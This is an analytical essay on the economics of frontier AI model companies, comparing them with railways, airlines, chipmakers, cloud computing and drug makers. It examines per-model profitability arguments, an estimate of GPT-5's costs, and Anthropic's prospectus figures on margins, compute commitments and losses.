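Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computers to other companies by the hour or second, has high operating margins even though it seems like the kind of business that Cahn expected to compete its prices down to marginal cost. Amazon has cut AWS prices 134 times since 2006, according to *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, but AWS's operating margin reached a record 39.5% in early 2025. The essay attributes this to how hard it is for customers to leave. A customer that has stored its data with AWS, trained its staff there and built software around its services faces a long and risky move to save a little money. An operating margin isn't a return on capital, and AWS needs a lot of capital, but its economics are clearly different from an airline's.

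Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that companies such as Apple and Nvidia design. An advanced factory costs around $20 billion, and TSMC has to develop a new manufacturing process every two or three years. In 2023, when demand for chips fell, it still earned about 26% on its shareholders' capital. Customers design each chip for one manufacturer's process, so moving it to another manufacturer means redesigning and retesting much of it. Very few other manufacturers can make the most advanced chips.

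TSMC has had to rebuild its advantage with every generation of chips, and it has managed to for decades. Its record is evidence against Buffett's rule of avoiding industries that change quickly, which he bases on the idea that "a moat that must be continuously rebuilt will eventually be no moat at all." Frontier models also need constant replacement, but this doesn't always destroy returns.

Medicines have a cost structure much like that of language models. A new drug takes years of research and trials, and about nine in ten of those that reach human trials fail. Once a drug works, another pill may cost only a few cents to make. A patent protects the price, but it lasts 20 years from filing, and testing takes up several of those years. When the main American patent on Pfizer's cholesterol drug Lipitor ended in November 2011, other companies could sell the same drug, and Lipitor's worldwide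 sales fell from $9.6 billion that year to $3.9 billion in 2012.

### Memory chips

Memory chips fall between the two groups. Around 20 companies made DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, in the mid-1990s. Many left the business or failed, including Germany's Qimonda in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron now make about 90% of all DRAM.

That shakeout didn't end the losses. Micron made $8.7 billion in its 2022 financial year and lost $5.8 billion in the next, around the time TSMC was earning 26%. Memory chips follow common industry standards, so a phone maker can replace one company's chips with another's. All three makers tend to expand when prices are high, but a new factory takes two or three years to build, so the new chips may reach the market after demand has weakened. By then the makers have already spent most of the money, so they keep the factories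 running at low prices, much as airlines keep flying when fares are low.

Even an industry with only three companies can lose billions if their products are interchangeable and they build too much at the same time.

### What separated the two groups

| Business | Could customers easily switch? | What kept rivals out? | What investors got |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | Sometimes, where lines ran close together | Little; Parliament approved most of the big wave of projects | A 64% fall in share prices |
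| American fibre, around 2000 | Yes | Little, while investors would lend | Bankruptcies |
| Memory chips | Yes | Cost and expertise, but not among the three makers | Large profits and large losses |
| Cloud computing | No | Cost, and customers' ties to their supplier | High margins |
| Advanced contract chip making | No | Cost and very rare expertise | High returns |
| Patented medicines | Not to a copy | The law, until the patent ends | High prices until the patent ends |

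Every business in the table spends heavily before it sells anything, so that spending can't explain the difference in their returns. The best explanation is whether customers have a reason to stay when a rival offers a lower price. Lipitor is the clearest evidence, because the product and the company stayed the same and only the patent protection changed.

Returns also depend on how much capacity companies build. In railways and fibre, companies built for demand that didn't arrive in time. Customers who can't easily leave only partly protect a company from this, since TSMC would also suffer if it built factories for chips nobody ordered.

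### Do writers choose the industries that fit?

Buffett chose cars and aviation after he knew how they had turned out. A fairer test would start with a list made for another purpose, such as Porter's figures for American industries. Airlines have the lowest return on invested capital on that list, but other industries that changed the world did well. Packaged software averaged 37.6%, pharmaceuticals 31.7% and semiconductors 21.3%, against 14.9% for all industries. The accounting treatment of research somewhat exaggerates those three returns, but probably not by enough to hide returns as low as the airlines'.

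The choice of dates can also change the result. Odlyzko notes that Britain had an earlier railway mania in the 1830s, about half the size of the one in the 1840s. Its share prices crashed too, but investors who held on did well. He told Harford that a third mania, in the 1860s, was a disaster for investors. Investors did well in only one of the three manias, but a writer who stopped in 1843 would have concluded that railways were an excellent investment. Many people did conclude that in 1844, which partly explains why the 1840s mania was so large.

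The successful cases are also a selective sample, because TSMC and AWS are individual businesses, while the railways and airlines they are compared with are whole industries. Some of TSMC's rivals have earned much less, and several large computer companies tried to sell cloud computing and gave up. Some airlines cover their cost of capital nearly every year, and some chip makers don't. The average model company could therefore earn a poor return while one or two do very well.

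### Neumann's essay on AI, and a reply

The retired venture investor Jerry Neumann compares AI with earlier technologies in his essay *AI Will Not Make You Rich* (2025). He divides each wave of technology into irruption, frenzy, synergy and maturity (yewknee, *AI Will Not Make You Rich*, 2025). Some inventions, such as the microprocessor, made fortunes for the people who built companies around them. Neumann thinks AI will be more like the shipping container, which made world trade far cheaper but "made only a single founder temporarily rich" (quoted in Meriwether-Hocker, *Jerry Neumann*, 2025).

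Container ships are a good example of the airline problem. They cost a lot, they carry standard boxes that fit any other line's ships, and an empty slot is worthless once the ship sails. Neumann expects much of the money going into AI to go to the wrong places. According to duncan.dev's *AI will not make you rich*, he advises working out which new markets will open when office work becomes cheaper, and investing in those.

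Cloud computing is the best counterexample to this. It came late in the computer age, and by the 2010s everybody could see that it would be important. Microsoft and Google had plenty of money to compete with Amazon, and prices fell repeatedly. Neumann's argument implies that customers should have received almost all the benefit, but the cloud companies kept a large part of it because customers found it hard to switch between them. Whether AI turns out like containers or like cloud computing depends on how hard it is for customers to switch suppliers, and we can't learn that from the shipping comparison.

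Odlyzko is skeptical of the railway comparison for a different reason. He told Harford that people in the 19th century at least understood how railways worked and what they were for, and he doesn't think that's true of generative AI. If he's right, the comparison is too optimistic.

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended one of Buffett's talks in 1999. According to Fortune's *What Jeff Bezos Learned from Warren Buffett* (2013), he was so interested that he asked for the lists of failed car and aircraft makers. Amazon later became one of the most valuable companies in the world, but its shares first fell by more than 90% from their December 1999 peak, and anyone who bought at that peak waited almost ten years to get their money back.

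## How does a frontier model make or lose money?

A frontier model has a cost structure much like a new medicine's, but its sales don't last nearly as long. Pfizer sold Lipitor under patent for well over a decade, while OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and replaced it after four months. The company therefore has to earn back the cost of a model's research very quickly, from the revenue left after paying to run it.

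### From research to replacement

Researchers begin work on a model by testing new designs, data and training methods on a small scale. They drop most of them, but the company pays for the chips whether or not an idea works. It then puts the best ideas into one final training run, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

The final training run can be a small part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used less compute on GPT-5's final run than on that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but probably more in total, counting experiments. OpenAI's yearly spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once suggested that GPT-4 cost $100 million to train. Air Street Press objected in 2024 that nobody could build an equally good model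 with $100 million without drawing on years of earlier models and infrastructure.

AI companies also pay for staff and data. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development in 2025. This included $8.3 billion on compute for research, $4.6 billion on staff, much of it in shares, and $1 billion on data, including payments to human experts.

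After release, a model starts to bring in revenue, and the company starts to pay for inference. Much of that inference earns nothing directly. In 2025 OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on answering paying users and about $4 billion on answering free ones, against revenue of about $13.1 billion. Its gross margin was about 66% if we count only the cost of serving paying users, and about 33% if we include free users. Foundamental compares leaving out the free users to an airline leaving passengers who fly free out of its cost per seat. The spending on free users may pay off, since some later subscribe and OpenAI has begun to show advertisements to some of them. But counting it as marketing raises the gross margin without reducing the company's total costs.

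Then a better model arrives, from the same company or a rival. Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook the original GPT-5 within three months. Air Street Press points out that airlines fly a plane for 20 to 30 years, while model companies struggle to keep a model going for 20 to 30 weeks. The company can keep selling the old model, but usually to fewer customers and at a lower price.

| Cost | When the company pays | Does it rise with use? |
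|---|---|---|
| Experiments, including failures | Before release | No |
| Final training run | Before release | No |
| Research staff and data | Mostly before release | No |
| Inference for paying users | After release | Yes, along with revenue |
| Inference for free users | After release | Yes, with little revenue |
| Sales, support and offices | Mostly after release | Partly |

### What sets the cost of a token

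The cost of producing a token on a given chip depends largely on how many users the chip serves at once and how many hours a day it has work to do.

To generate each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters, which are many billions of numbers, from its memory. Reading them takes longer than the arithmetic for a single user, so a chip that serves one person spends most of its time waiting. But the chip can read the parameters once and use them for many people's requests in the same step, which engineers call batching.

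Suppose a server full of AI chips costs $36 an hour. Serving one user at a time, it produces 100 tokens a second, or 360,000 an hour, so a million tokens cost $100. Serving 100 users together, it produces only 50 tokens a second for each user but 18 million an hour in total, so a million tokens cost $2. If the server is busy for only half the day, it produces half as many tokens for the same rent, and the cost rises to $4 per million.

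Bigger batches make tokens cheaper but answers slower. A company with many customers can fill its batches more easily than a small one. The chip's memory also has to hold the conversation of every user it is serving, so long conversations limit how many people it can serve at once. Engineers keep finding ways around these limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that the company regularly made changes that left its models about 50% more efficient to run.

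A lower price per token doesn't always make an answer cheaper, because the answer may use more tokens. At $2 per million tokens, a 500-token answer costs a tenth of a cent. A reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, might use 10,000 tokens on the same question and cost 2 cents. FutureSearch (2024), a research company, estimated the gross margin on OpenAI's API at about 75% in mid-2024. It later judged its conclusion about profitability too optimistic because its calculation left out the number of tokens in an answer.

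### Idle chips and empty seats

Inference costs rise with use over several years, but they are largely fixed during a compute commitment, so an idle chip-hour wastes money just as an empty airline seat does.

Unlike an airline with an empty seat at takeoff, a company that builds models can give an idle chip other work. Anthropic uses the same compute to develop models, speed up its own staff and serve customers, according to Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. A large training run needs many connected chips for weeks, so a few quiet hours at night are better suited to small experiments. A longer shortage of customers can free enough chips for a bigger run.

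Amodei explained how this affects profit on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. A company chooses how much compute to buy before it knows how much its customers will use, so the split between inference and research depends on demand. In his simplified example, a company spends $100 billion a year on compute, half for inference and half for research. The inference supports $150 billion of revenue, for a profit of $50 billion. The other rows below use the same ratio of $3 of revenue to $1 of inference.

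| Revenue | Compute for inference | Compute left for research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 billion | $30 billion | $70 billion | −$10 billion |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | +$50 billion |
| $210 billion | $70 billion | $30 billion | +$110 billion |

On this account, a company makes a profit when it underestimates demand and a loss when it overestimates it. The company in the first row lost money, but unlike an airline with empty planes, it also did more research than it had planned.

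That research may not be worth what it cost. Amodei himself says the returns diminish, so raising research spending from $50 billion to $70 billion would produce only a slightly better model. The research also doesn't cover this year's costs. He said a company would go bankrupt if it signed contracts on the assumption that very powerful AI would bring in trillions of dollars from mid-2027 and this happened a year later instead. Fortune (2026) reports that this is why he has been more cautious about spending than the hyperscalers.

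Being able to use spare chips for research also affects prices. An airline gains from almost any fare for an empty seat, but a model company gains from selling tokens on an idle chip only if they bring in more than the chip would be worth in research. This should make the model company a little less willing to cut prices. But if every company puts its spare chips into research, better models may arrive sooner and each may have less time to earn money.

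*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes how Anthropic bought extra compute at short notice in 2026, when demand outran its long-term contracts. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on this in the third quarter alone. Sacra reports that the ratio of Anthropic's revenue to its spending on compute and infrastructure fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third, mainly because short-term compute costs more. So a company whose chips are all in use may still not earn a good margin if it has to rent some of them at a high price, just as an airline would have to pay more to lease extra planes in the middle of summer.

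Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and less than a third of that went to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. In principle it could have moved some of its research compute to inference, but it would then have fallen behind on its next model.

### Lifetime profit

The money a model makes over its life is:

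Lifetime profit = monthly gross profit × months in use − development cost

Suppose a model costs $4 billion to develop and brings in $1.5 billion a month at a gross margin of 60%. Its gross profit is $0.9 billion a month, so it breaks even after about four and a half months. After four months it has lost $0.4 billion, and after eight months it has made a profit of $3.2 billion.

The result is very sensitive to the gross margin:

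| Gross margin | Monthly gross profit | After 4 months | After 8 months | Months to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $0.45 billion | −$2.2 billion | −$0.4 billion | 8.9 |
| 60% | $0.90 billion | −$0.4 billion | +$3.2 billion | 4.4 |
| 75% | $1.13 billion | +$0.5 billion | +$5.0 billion | 3.6 |

At a 60% margin, a rival that makes the model obsolete after four months instead of eight costs the company $3.6 billion. This can turn a good investment into a bad one even if the rival takes no customers in the first four months.

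The formula slightly overstates the model's profitability because it leaves out sales staff and offices and ignores the cost of tying up money before release. If the company spends the $4 billion an average of six months before release, and its investors could earn 10% a year elsewhere, the model has to earn back another $0.2 billion and breaks even after about 4.7 months. The formula also assumes steady revenue, but revenue may climb after release and fall once a better model appears.

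### Amodei's argument

In an interview published on 30 July 2025, Alex Kantrowitz of the Big Technology Podcast asked Amodei how long Anthropic would take to become profitable, given an expected loss of about $3 billion that year. Amodei replied that running the models was already "fairly profitable", that salaries and buildings were a fairly small expense, and that the big cost was training the next model (transcript by The Singju Post, 2025).

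He gave an example with invented numbers, and repeated it a week later on Cheeky Pint, a podcast by Stripe co-founder John Collison. A company trains a model for $100 million in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. In 2024 the company also spends $1 billion on the next model, which brings in $2 billion in 2025. In 2025 it spends $10 billion on the model after that.

| Year | Revenue from the previous year's model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
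|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

Each model released for sale has brought in twice what it cost, yet the company's losses keep growing. The Decoder quotes him as saying, "Every model is profitable, but the company is unprofitable every year."

If a model costs C and brings in r × C the next year, when the company spends g × C on the next model, the company's profit that year is (r − g) × C. In the example, r is 2 and g is 10, so the company loses eight times what its last model cost. It keeps losing money as long as g is greater than r, however good its models are. If training costs grew by only 50% a year, the company would make a profit without any improvement in its models.

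Amodei's example leaves out the cost of inference, as he said. Revenue of twice the training cost yields a profit only if the gross margin is above 50%. At a margin of 30%, the $100 million model earns a gross profit of $60 million on $200 million of revenue and never recovers its training cost. His February 2026 version includes inference. A model brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, a gross margin of 75%. After its $1 billion training cost, it makes $2 billion, while the company spends $10 billion on its successor.

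Customers would also have to pay about ten times as much for each new generation. The example assumes that every model returns about twice its cost, even as that cost rises from $100 million to $10 billion, as Dubach notes in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*. Amodei expects this because he thinks better models are worth much more to businesses. He told Kantrowitz that perhaps 1% of consumers would care if a chatbot's biochemistry improved from undergraduate to graduate level, but a drug company such as Pfizer might pay ten times as much.

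Each model also needs enough time on sale to earn back its cost. The example assumes a full year. Dubach argues that if an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, matches a $10 billion model after six months, the $10 billion model may never earn its expected return. Foundamental makes a similar objection to Amodei's comparison with drug development. It agrees that a company should account for each model as a separate project with its own costs and end date. But a model company has no patent to protect its price while it recovers its research costs, as a drug company does.

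Collison suggested that models were earning back their costs in nine to twelve months. Foundamental attributes those figures to Amodei, but Amodei declined to make any specific claim and said only that the business looked "very viable" model by model.

The assumption that the losses come from growth is the hardest to defend. Amodei told Collison that the spending could end in two ways. Larger models might become too expensive for anyone to build, which would leave a large and very profitable business. Or models might stop improving, in which case the company would write off its last big investment and return to its earlier size. He told Kantrowitz that a company that stopped investing in new models would probably still have a viable business selling its existing ones.

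Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, disputed this, saying that a company that stopped training would make a profit for two months and then lose its margin because it no longer had the best model. On this view, much of what a company spends on the next model goes to keeping the revenue it already has. Similarly, an airline that left the cost of replacing its planes out of its accounts would look profitable until the planes wore out.

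Amodei replied that training costs must eventually level off, because they can't grow faster than the economy forever, and that profits would appear then. Patel answered that margins depend on being better than the alternatives, so the model companies would have to keep improving forever to keep making money. Amodei disagreed, since he expects only three or four companies to remain in the market. If costs stop growing while one company is still clearly ahead, it can make a profit. But if they stop growing because further research brings little improvement, rivals have time to catch up, and the leader may lose its margin.

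### Testing the argument on GPT-5

Sevilla and colleagues published a test of the argument with the newsletter Exponential View in January 2026. OpenAI doesn't report costs for each model, so they analyzed everything it sold while GPT-5 was its main model, from 7 August to 11 December 2025, including ChatGPT subscriptions and older models. They used press reports and statements by OpenAI and its staff.

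OpenAI's revenue first passed $1 billion a month in July and reached about $1.7 billion a month by the end of the year, so they estimated about $6 billion for the period. For inference, they started from a reported margin of 33% for the whole of 2025, which implies $8.8 billion of inference costs, and assigned a share of it to GPT-5's four months in proportion to revenue. These are their figures after a revision in March 2026:

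| August to December 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.1 |
| Inference, including free users | 4.3 |
| Staff, other than for research | 1.2 |
| Sales and marketing | 0.5 |
| Legal, offices and administration | 0.2 |
| Result before research | −0.1 |

Gross profit was therefore about $2 billion, a margin of about 30%. After other running costs but before research spending, OpenAI roughly broke even. The table also leaves out the roughly 20% of revenue that OpenAI agreed to give Microsoft, which would take another $1.2 billion.

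To estimate development cost, Sevilla and colleagues counted all of OpenAI's research spending between the release of its previous reasoning model, o3, on 16 April and the release of GPT-5 on 7 August. Because spending grew through the year, they attributed about 35% of the year's $15 billion to those months, or a little over $5 billion. Subtracting that from $2 billion of gross profit leaves a loss of about $3 billion.

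The original January version estimated a higher gross profit. A commenter in a Hacker News thread started by swolpers quotes it as $3 billion, still well below the $5 billion for research. On 6 March, after new information and comments from people familiar with the matter, Sevilla and colleagues raised their estimate of inference costs. They also lowered their marketing estimate because it had included the cost of serving free users. The revision increased the estimated loss but didn't change the conclusion.

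GPT-5 could not have earned back $5 billion in four months at any plausible gross margin. Estimates of its margin range from 25% to 45%, and even 45% would have given only about $2.7 billion in gross profit. OpenAI would have needed a margin above 80%, higher than most software companies have. At its actual rate of about half a billion dollars in gross profit a month, GPT-5 would have needed about ten months.

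The estimates for staff and marketing are much less certain. Sevilla and colleagues assumed that 40% of staff pay went to running the products, because about 40% of compute did, and they call marketing their least certain figure. Neither estimate affects gross profit. Outsiders may need fewer such guesses in future, because Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how it divides its compute. Epoch AI has commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic, but it says that neither company reviewed the analysis.

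Four months is much shorter than the year in Amodei's example, so the next comparison uses his timing. OpenAI's gross profit for the whole of 2025 was about $4.3 billion, and its research compute in 2024 cost about $5 billion. The 2025 products therefore did not quite recover the previous year's research costs, even with pay and data left out. In the formula above, r was below 1, whereas Amodei's examples assume 2 or 3.

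GPT-5 could still be a good investment. Sevilla and colleagues point out that a model can lose money and still attract customers and persuade investors to fund the next one. They note that Uber lost money for 14 years before its first profitable year in 2023. OpenAI's revenue was also roughly tripling each year, so later models could earn far more. One company's result in 2025 also doesn't apply to all of them. According to Sacra, Anthropic's operating loss for the first nine months of 2026 was only $1.3 billion after paying for all its research, so its existing models were nearly covering the cost of the next ones.

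### Should the next model share the bill?

The weakest part of the GPT-5 estimate is the choice of which research to count. Some of what OpenAI learned between April and August will also help it build later models, so charging all of that period's research to GPT-5 overstates the model's cost. But the estimate leaves out earlier work that GPT-5 benefited from, including OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1.

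A fair account of a model's cost has to include both the earlier research it uses and the part of its own research that is useful for the next model. Suppose that each model costs twice as much to develop as the last, and that half of that spending remains useful for the next. A $4 billion model then uses $1 billion of research from its $2 billion predecessor, and $2 billion of its own research is useful for its successor. Its development cost is therefore 4 + 1 − 2 = $3 billion. In the worked example above, this turns the loss of $0.4 billion after four months into a profit of $0.6 billion.

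This adjustment only moves the cost to a later model, which then has to earn more to break even. It helps the current model only because spending is growing, so the research cost moved off each model is larger than the cost moved onto it. If the company never builds a successor, no later model can take on the research cost, and the last model has to bear 4 + 1 = $5 billion. Carrying research forward therefore makes the latest model look best when spending is rising fast, before anyone knows whether the next model will earn back its costs.

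To break even on its $2 billion of gross profit, GPT-5 would need about 60% of the $5 billion to belong to later models, after subtracting the cost of any research it inherited from earlier ones. That is possible, but the available figures aren't enough to confirm it. Failed experiments also have to be paid for, and a company that charges each model only for the ideas that worked won't count the cost of the failed ones against any model. Drug companies face the same problem, since profits from their successful medicines have to cover the cost of those that fail in trials.

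One way around this problem is to judge several models together, so that the calculation includes both the research and the later models that use it. Sevilla and colleagues did this by adding GPT-5.2, which replaced GPT-5 in December. By early March 2026 the two models had earned about $4 billion in gross profit, but they had cost more than $7 billion to develop, including at least two additional months of research. At February's gross profit of about $0.7 billion a month, they would have needed more than four more months to break even, provided OpenAI spent nothing on another model in the meantime.

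## What do the model companies' accounts show?

Sevilla and colleagues had to estimate GPT-5's costs from press reports because OpenAI doesn't publish its accounts. Anthropic had to publish its own before it could list on the stock market. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, gives results up to June, and an amendment a week later adds July to September. In early 2025 Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue. By the second quarter of 2026 it was spending $0.48 and made an operating profit, but in the third quarter it made a loss again.

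### Revenue, compute and the operating result

Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it was $16.3 billion, about 14 times the figure for the same months a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The table uses the filing's numbers as given by Rijo (2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The first-quarter figures are the first-half figures minus the second-quarter figures.

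| 2026, $ billion | Revenue | Operating expenses | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 4.73 | 6.40 | −1.67 |
| April to June | 11.56 | 10.58 | +0.97 |
| July to September | 16.96 | 17.52 | −0.57 |

The improvement up to June came mostly from revenue growing faster than spending on compute. Ratios in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) imply that Anthropic spent about $3.0 billion on compute in the last quarter of 2025, when its revenue was about $2.1 billion. Two quarters later, it spent $5.6 billion on compute and its revenue was $11.6 billion. Most of that compute went to research, so it didn't have to grow with revenue.

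Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Anthropic blames its third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice and a $2.0 billion charge for matching its employees' charitable donations. The donation charge was non-cash and has little to do with running models. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion that quarter.

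The short-term compute is more relevant to the airline comparison because it is a cost of doing business. Sacra's ratio for the quarter implies total compute spending of about $9.9 billion, so Anthropic rented about half of its compute at short notice. Anthropic doesn't say exactly how much extra this cost. If the same chips were a third cheaper on a long contract, Anthropic would have saved about $1.7 billion and made an operating profit of $1.1 billion even after the donation charge.

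Anthropic also reports an "adjusted" operating profit, which was $2.46 billion in the third quarter, or 15% of revenue, down from 19% in the second. This measure excludes the donation charge and the shares that Anthropic gives its staff as pay. Share pay uses no cash, but it is a cost to existing shareholders because each new share reduces their portion of the business. The adjusted figure therefore overstates what shareholders earn, while the reported loss makes the running business look worse than it is.

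Tully finds that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, although the company reported an operating loss of $693 million. Anthropic spent only $482 million on equipment and buildings over the same period, which left about $3.45 billion. An airline that rented all its planes would also spend little on equipment, but it would still owe rent the following year.

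Nolan reports that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is about 5% of second-quarter revenue, and higher usage added roughly ten times as much as the price cuts took away.

### Why the net loss was $80.7 billion

Anthropic's operating loss for the first half of 2026 was $0.7 billion and its net loss was $80.7 billion. Nearly all of the difference came from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares.

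Suppose an investor lends a company $100 on notes that will turn into shares currently worth $100. The company's valuation then quadruples, so the shares are worth $400. The company now has to show a debt of $400 in its accounts and record the $300 increase as a loss, although it has paid nobody. The debt disappears once the notes become shares. If the valuation had halved instead, the company would have recorded a gain of $50.

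The loss is real for the earlier shareholders, who own a smaller part of the company because they gave the noteholders a claim that turned out to be worth far more than the noteholders paid. But this moves wealth from one group of investors to another. It isn't a cost of building or running models, and it doesn't affect the return on the capital the company uses.

Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, subtracts $72 billion for the notes from the loss and describes the remaining $8 billion or so as an operating loss. The operating loss in the filing is $693 million, so most of that $8 billion must also come from non-operating items. These could include derivatives and SAFEs (agreements under which an investor pays now for shares that the company will issue later), which Anthropic revalues in the same way as the notes.

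The same pattern held in the third quarter, when revaluing the notes and similar contracts accounted for $21.9 billion of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Mowshowitz regards the notes as effectively converted already. The charges should stop when the notes formally become shares.

### What the 85% margin measures

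The day after the prospectus appeared, many readers were struck by a much more flattering number, the one in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. It matches Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. Kahn reports that this cost was $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.28 billion.

Anthropic's gross margin was much lower a year earlier. Kahn adds that the cost of serving customers rose 135% in a year, which implies that it was about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025. Revenue in that period was $1.16 billion, so the gross margin was about 12%. Over the next year, revenue rose 14-fold, much faster than the cost of serving customers.

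The table shows where each $100 of revenue went in the first half of 2026. It uses Downing's total of $8.9 billion for compute.

| For each $100 of revenue | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compute for serving customers | $15 |
| Other compute, mostly for research | $40 |
| Everything else, including staff, share pay and sales | $50 |
| Operating result | −$4 |

(The amounts add up to slightly more than $100 because of rounding.)

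Kahn gives a higher figure, $9.7 billion, and describes it as compute for research alone. That can't be right if the other figures are, because adding the $2.4 billion for customers would bring the half-year's compute to $12.1 billion. The second quarter accounts for $5.6 billion, which would leave $6.5 billion for the first quarter, more than all of Anthropic's operating expenses in that quarter. The $9.7 billion is probably a slightly wider measure of all the company's compute and infrastructure.

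The way Anthropic records sales through cloud marketplaces may also make its gross margin look higher. When a business buys Claude through a cloud company, the cloud company keeps a fee. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found that Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and books the fee as an expense. Suppose a customer pays $100, the marketplace keeps $20 and serving the customer costs $15. Anthropic has $65 left after both costs, but its gross margin is 85% if the fee counts as a sales cost and 65% if it counts as a cost of serving the customer.

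A gross margin of 85%, even if accurate, is little evidence of whether a company covers all its costs. In the airline example earlier, each passenger adds only $15 to the cost of a flight, and a full plane breaks even at a fare of $135. At that fare, the airline's margin over marginal cost is 89%, but it makes no profit. The 85% does show that Anthropic was selling tokens for about seven times what they cost to produce, so competition had not yet pushed its prices close to marginal cost.

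### Fixed payments and cancellable sales

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, mainly because they count different contracts.

| What the total counts | Amount |
|---|---|
| The part of seven large contracts that Anthropic can't cancel (Tully) | $441 billion |
| Cloud compute from its main partners (Kahn) | At least $475 billion |
| All seven contracts, including the parts it can cancel (Tully) | $630 billion |
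| Cloud compute plus leases of chips (Kahn) | Up to $750 billion |
| All purchase commitments and leases in the November amendment | $895.4 billion |

The $895.4 billion total includes contracts that Anthropic signed after September and leases that haven't started. EconoTimes reports that $213.8 billion of it is for arrangements that Anthropic may be able to end or that depend on conditions not yet met. Without those, the total is about $682 billion. The $895.4 billion excludes contracts with no fixed price, which Anthropic expects to cost another $150 billion to $175 billion.

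Anthropic's commitment under one contract is much larger if it includes payments that the company could cancel. Anthropic pays SpaceX, the rocket company, $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, according to Cape Fear Advisors, which cites SpaceX's prospectus. The 31 payments from November 2026 add up to nearly $39 billion. But either company can end the deal on 90 days' notice, so the amount that Anthropic can't avoid paying is closer to $4 billion.

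About half of the $895.4 billion in commitments falls due by the end of 2030, and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the 12 months from the end of September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $67.8 billion a year, so its sales would need to grow to cover that amount. Some of the money will buy or lease equipment that lasts for several years, so it won't all count as a cost of one year.

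Customers have promised Anthropic far less. At the end of June, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, according to Kahn. Usage fees, which rise and fall with customers' use, brought in 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Damodaran notes that five customers account for a quarter of revenue, so a single large customer's decision could matter.

A company with the costs that Anthropic had in the third quarter, on its adjusted measure, spends $58 on compute and $27 on everything else for each $100 of revenue, which leaves a profit of $15. A 20% fall in customers' use would put that profit at risk.

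| | Before | After, if compute is fixed | After, if compute falls with sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 | $80 |
| Compute | $58 | $58 | $46 |
| Other costs | $27 | $27 | $27 |
| Operating profit | $15 | −$5 | $7 |

Airlines have the same mismatch, since they lease aircraft for years and sell most tickets a few weeks or months ahead. But their margins are much thinner, so a smaller fall in sales is enough to cause a loss.

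Anthropic's position is safer than it appears from the two totals. Customers who can leave may still stay, and so far they have spent more. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year before. But that figure covers a period of rapid adoption, and Damodaran cautions that nobody has yet seen how companies treat their AI spending in bad times. Anthropic is also trying to move large customers onto multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, in exchange for cheaper tokens.

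Anthropic also had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line, enough for about two years of payments at the coming year's rate. A long contract is worth having while short-term compute costs more than long-term compute. But if new data centres end the shortage, both prices could fall together. Rivals would then be able to rent chips for less than Anthropic has agreed to pay, and could undercut its prices.

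### OpenAI, Zhipu and MiniMax

OpenAI's reported results are much worse than Anthropic's. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, or 160% of revenue. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. That loss was smaller relative to revenue, at 109%, but in dollars it was more than twice the 2025 quarterly average of $5.2 billion. Adjusted results usually leave out pay in shares, so the full loss for the quarter was probably larger.

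Research doesn't explain the whole of OpenAI's 2025 loss. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that it spent about $15 billion on research and development that year. Even if we treat all of that as investment, OpenAI still lost about $6 billion. Amodei's claim that each model makes money while the company loses it therefore doesn't fit OpenAI's 2025 accounts, unless the research estimate is much too low. The free users described in the last section account for perhaps $4 billion of the remaining loss, and Microsoft's share of revenue for another $2.6 billion.

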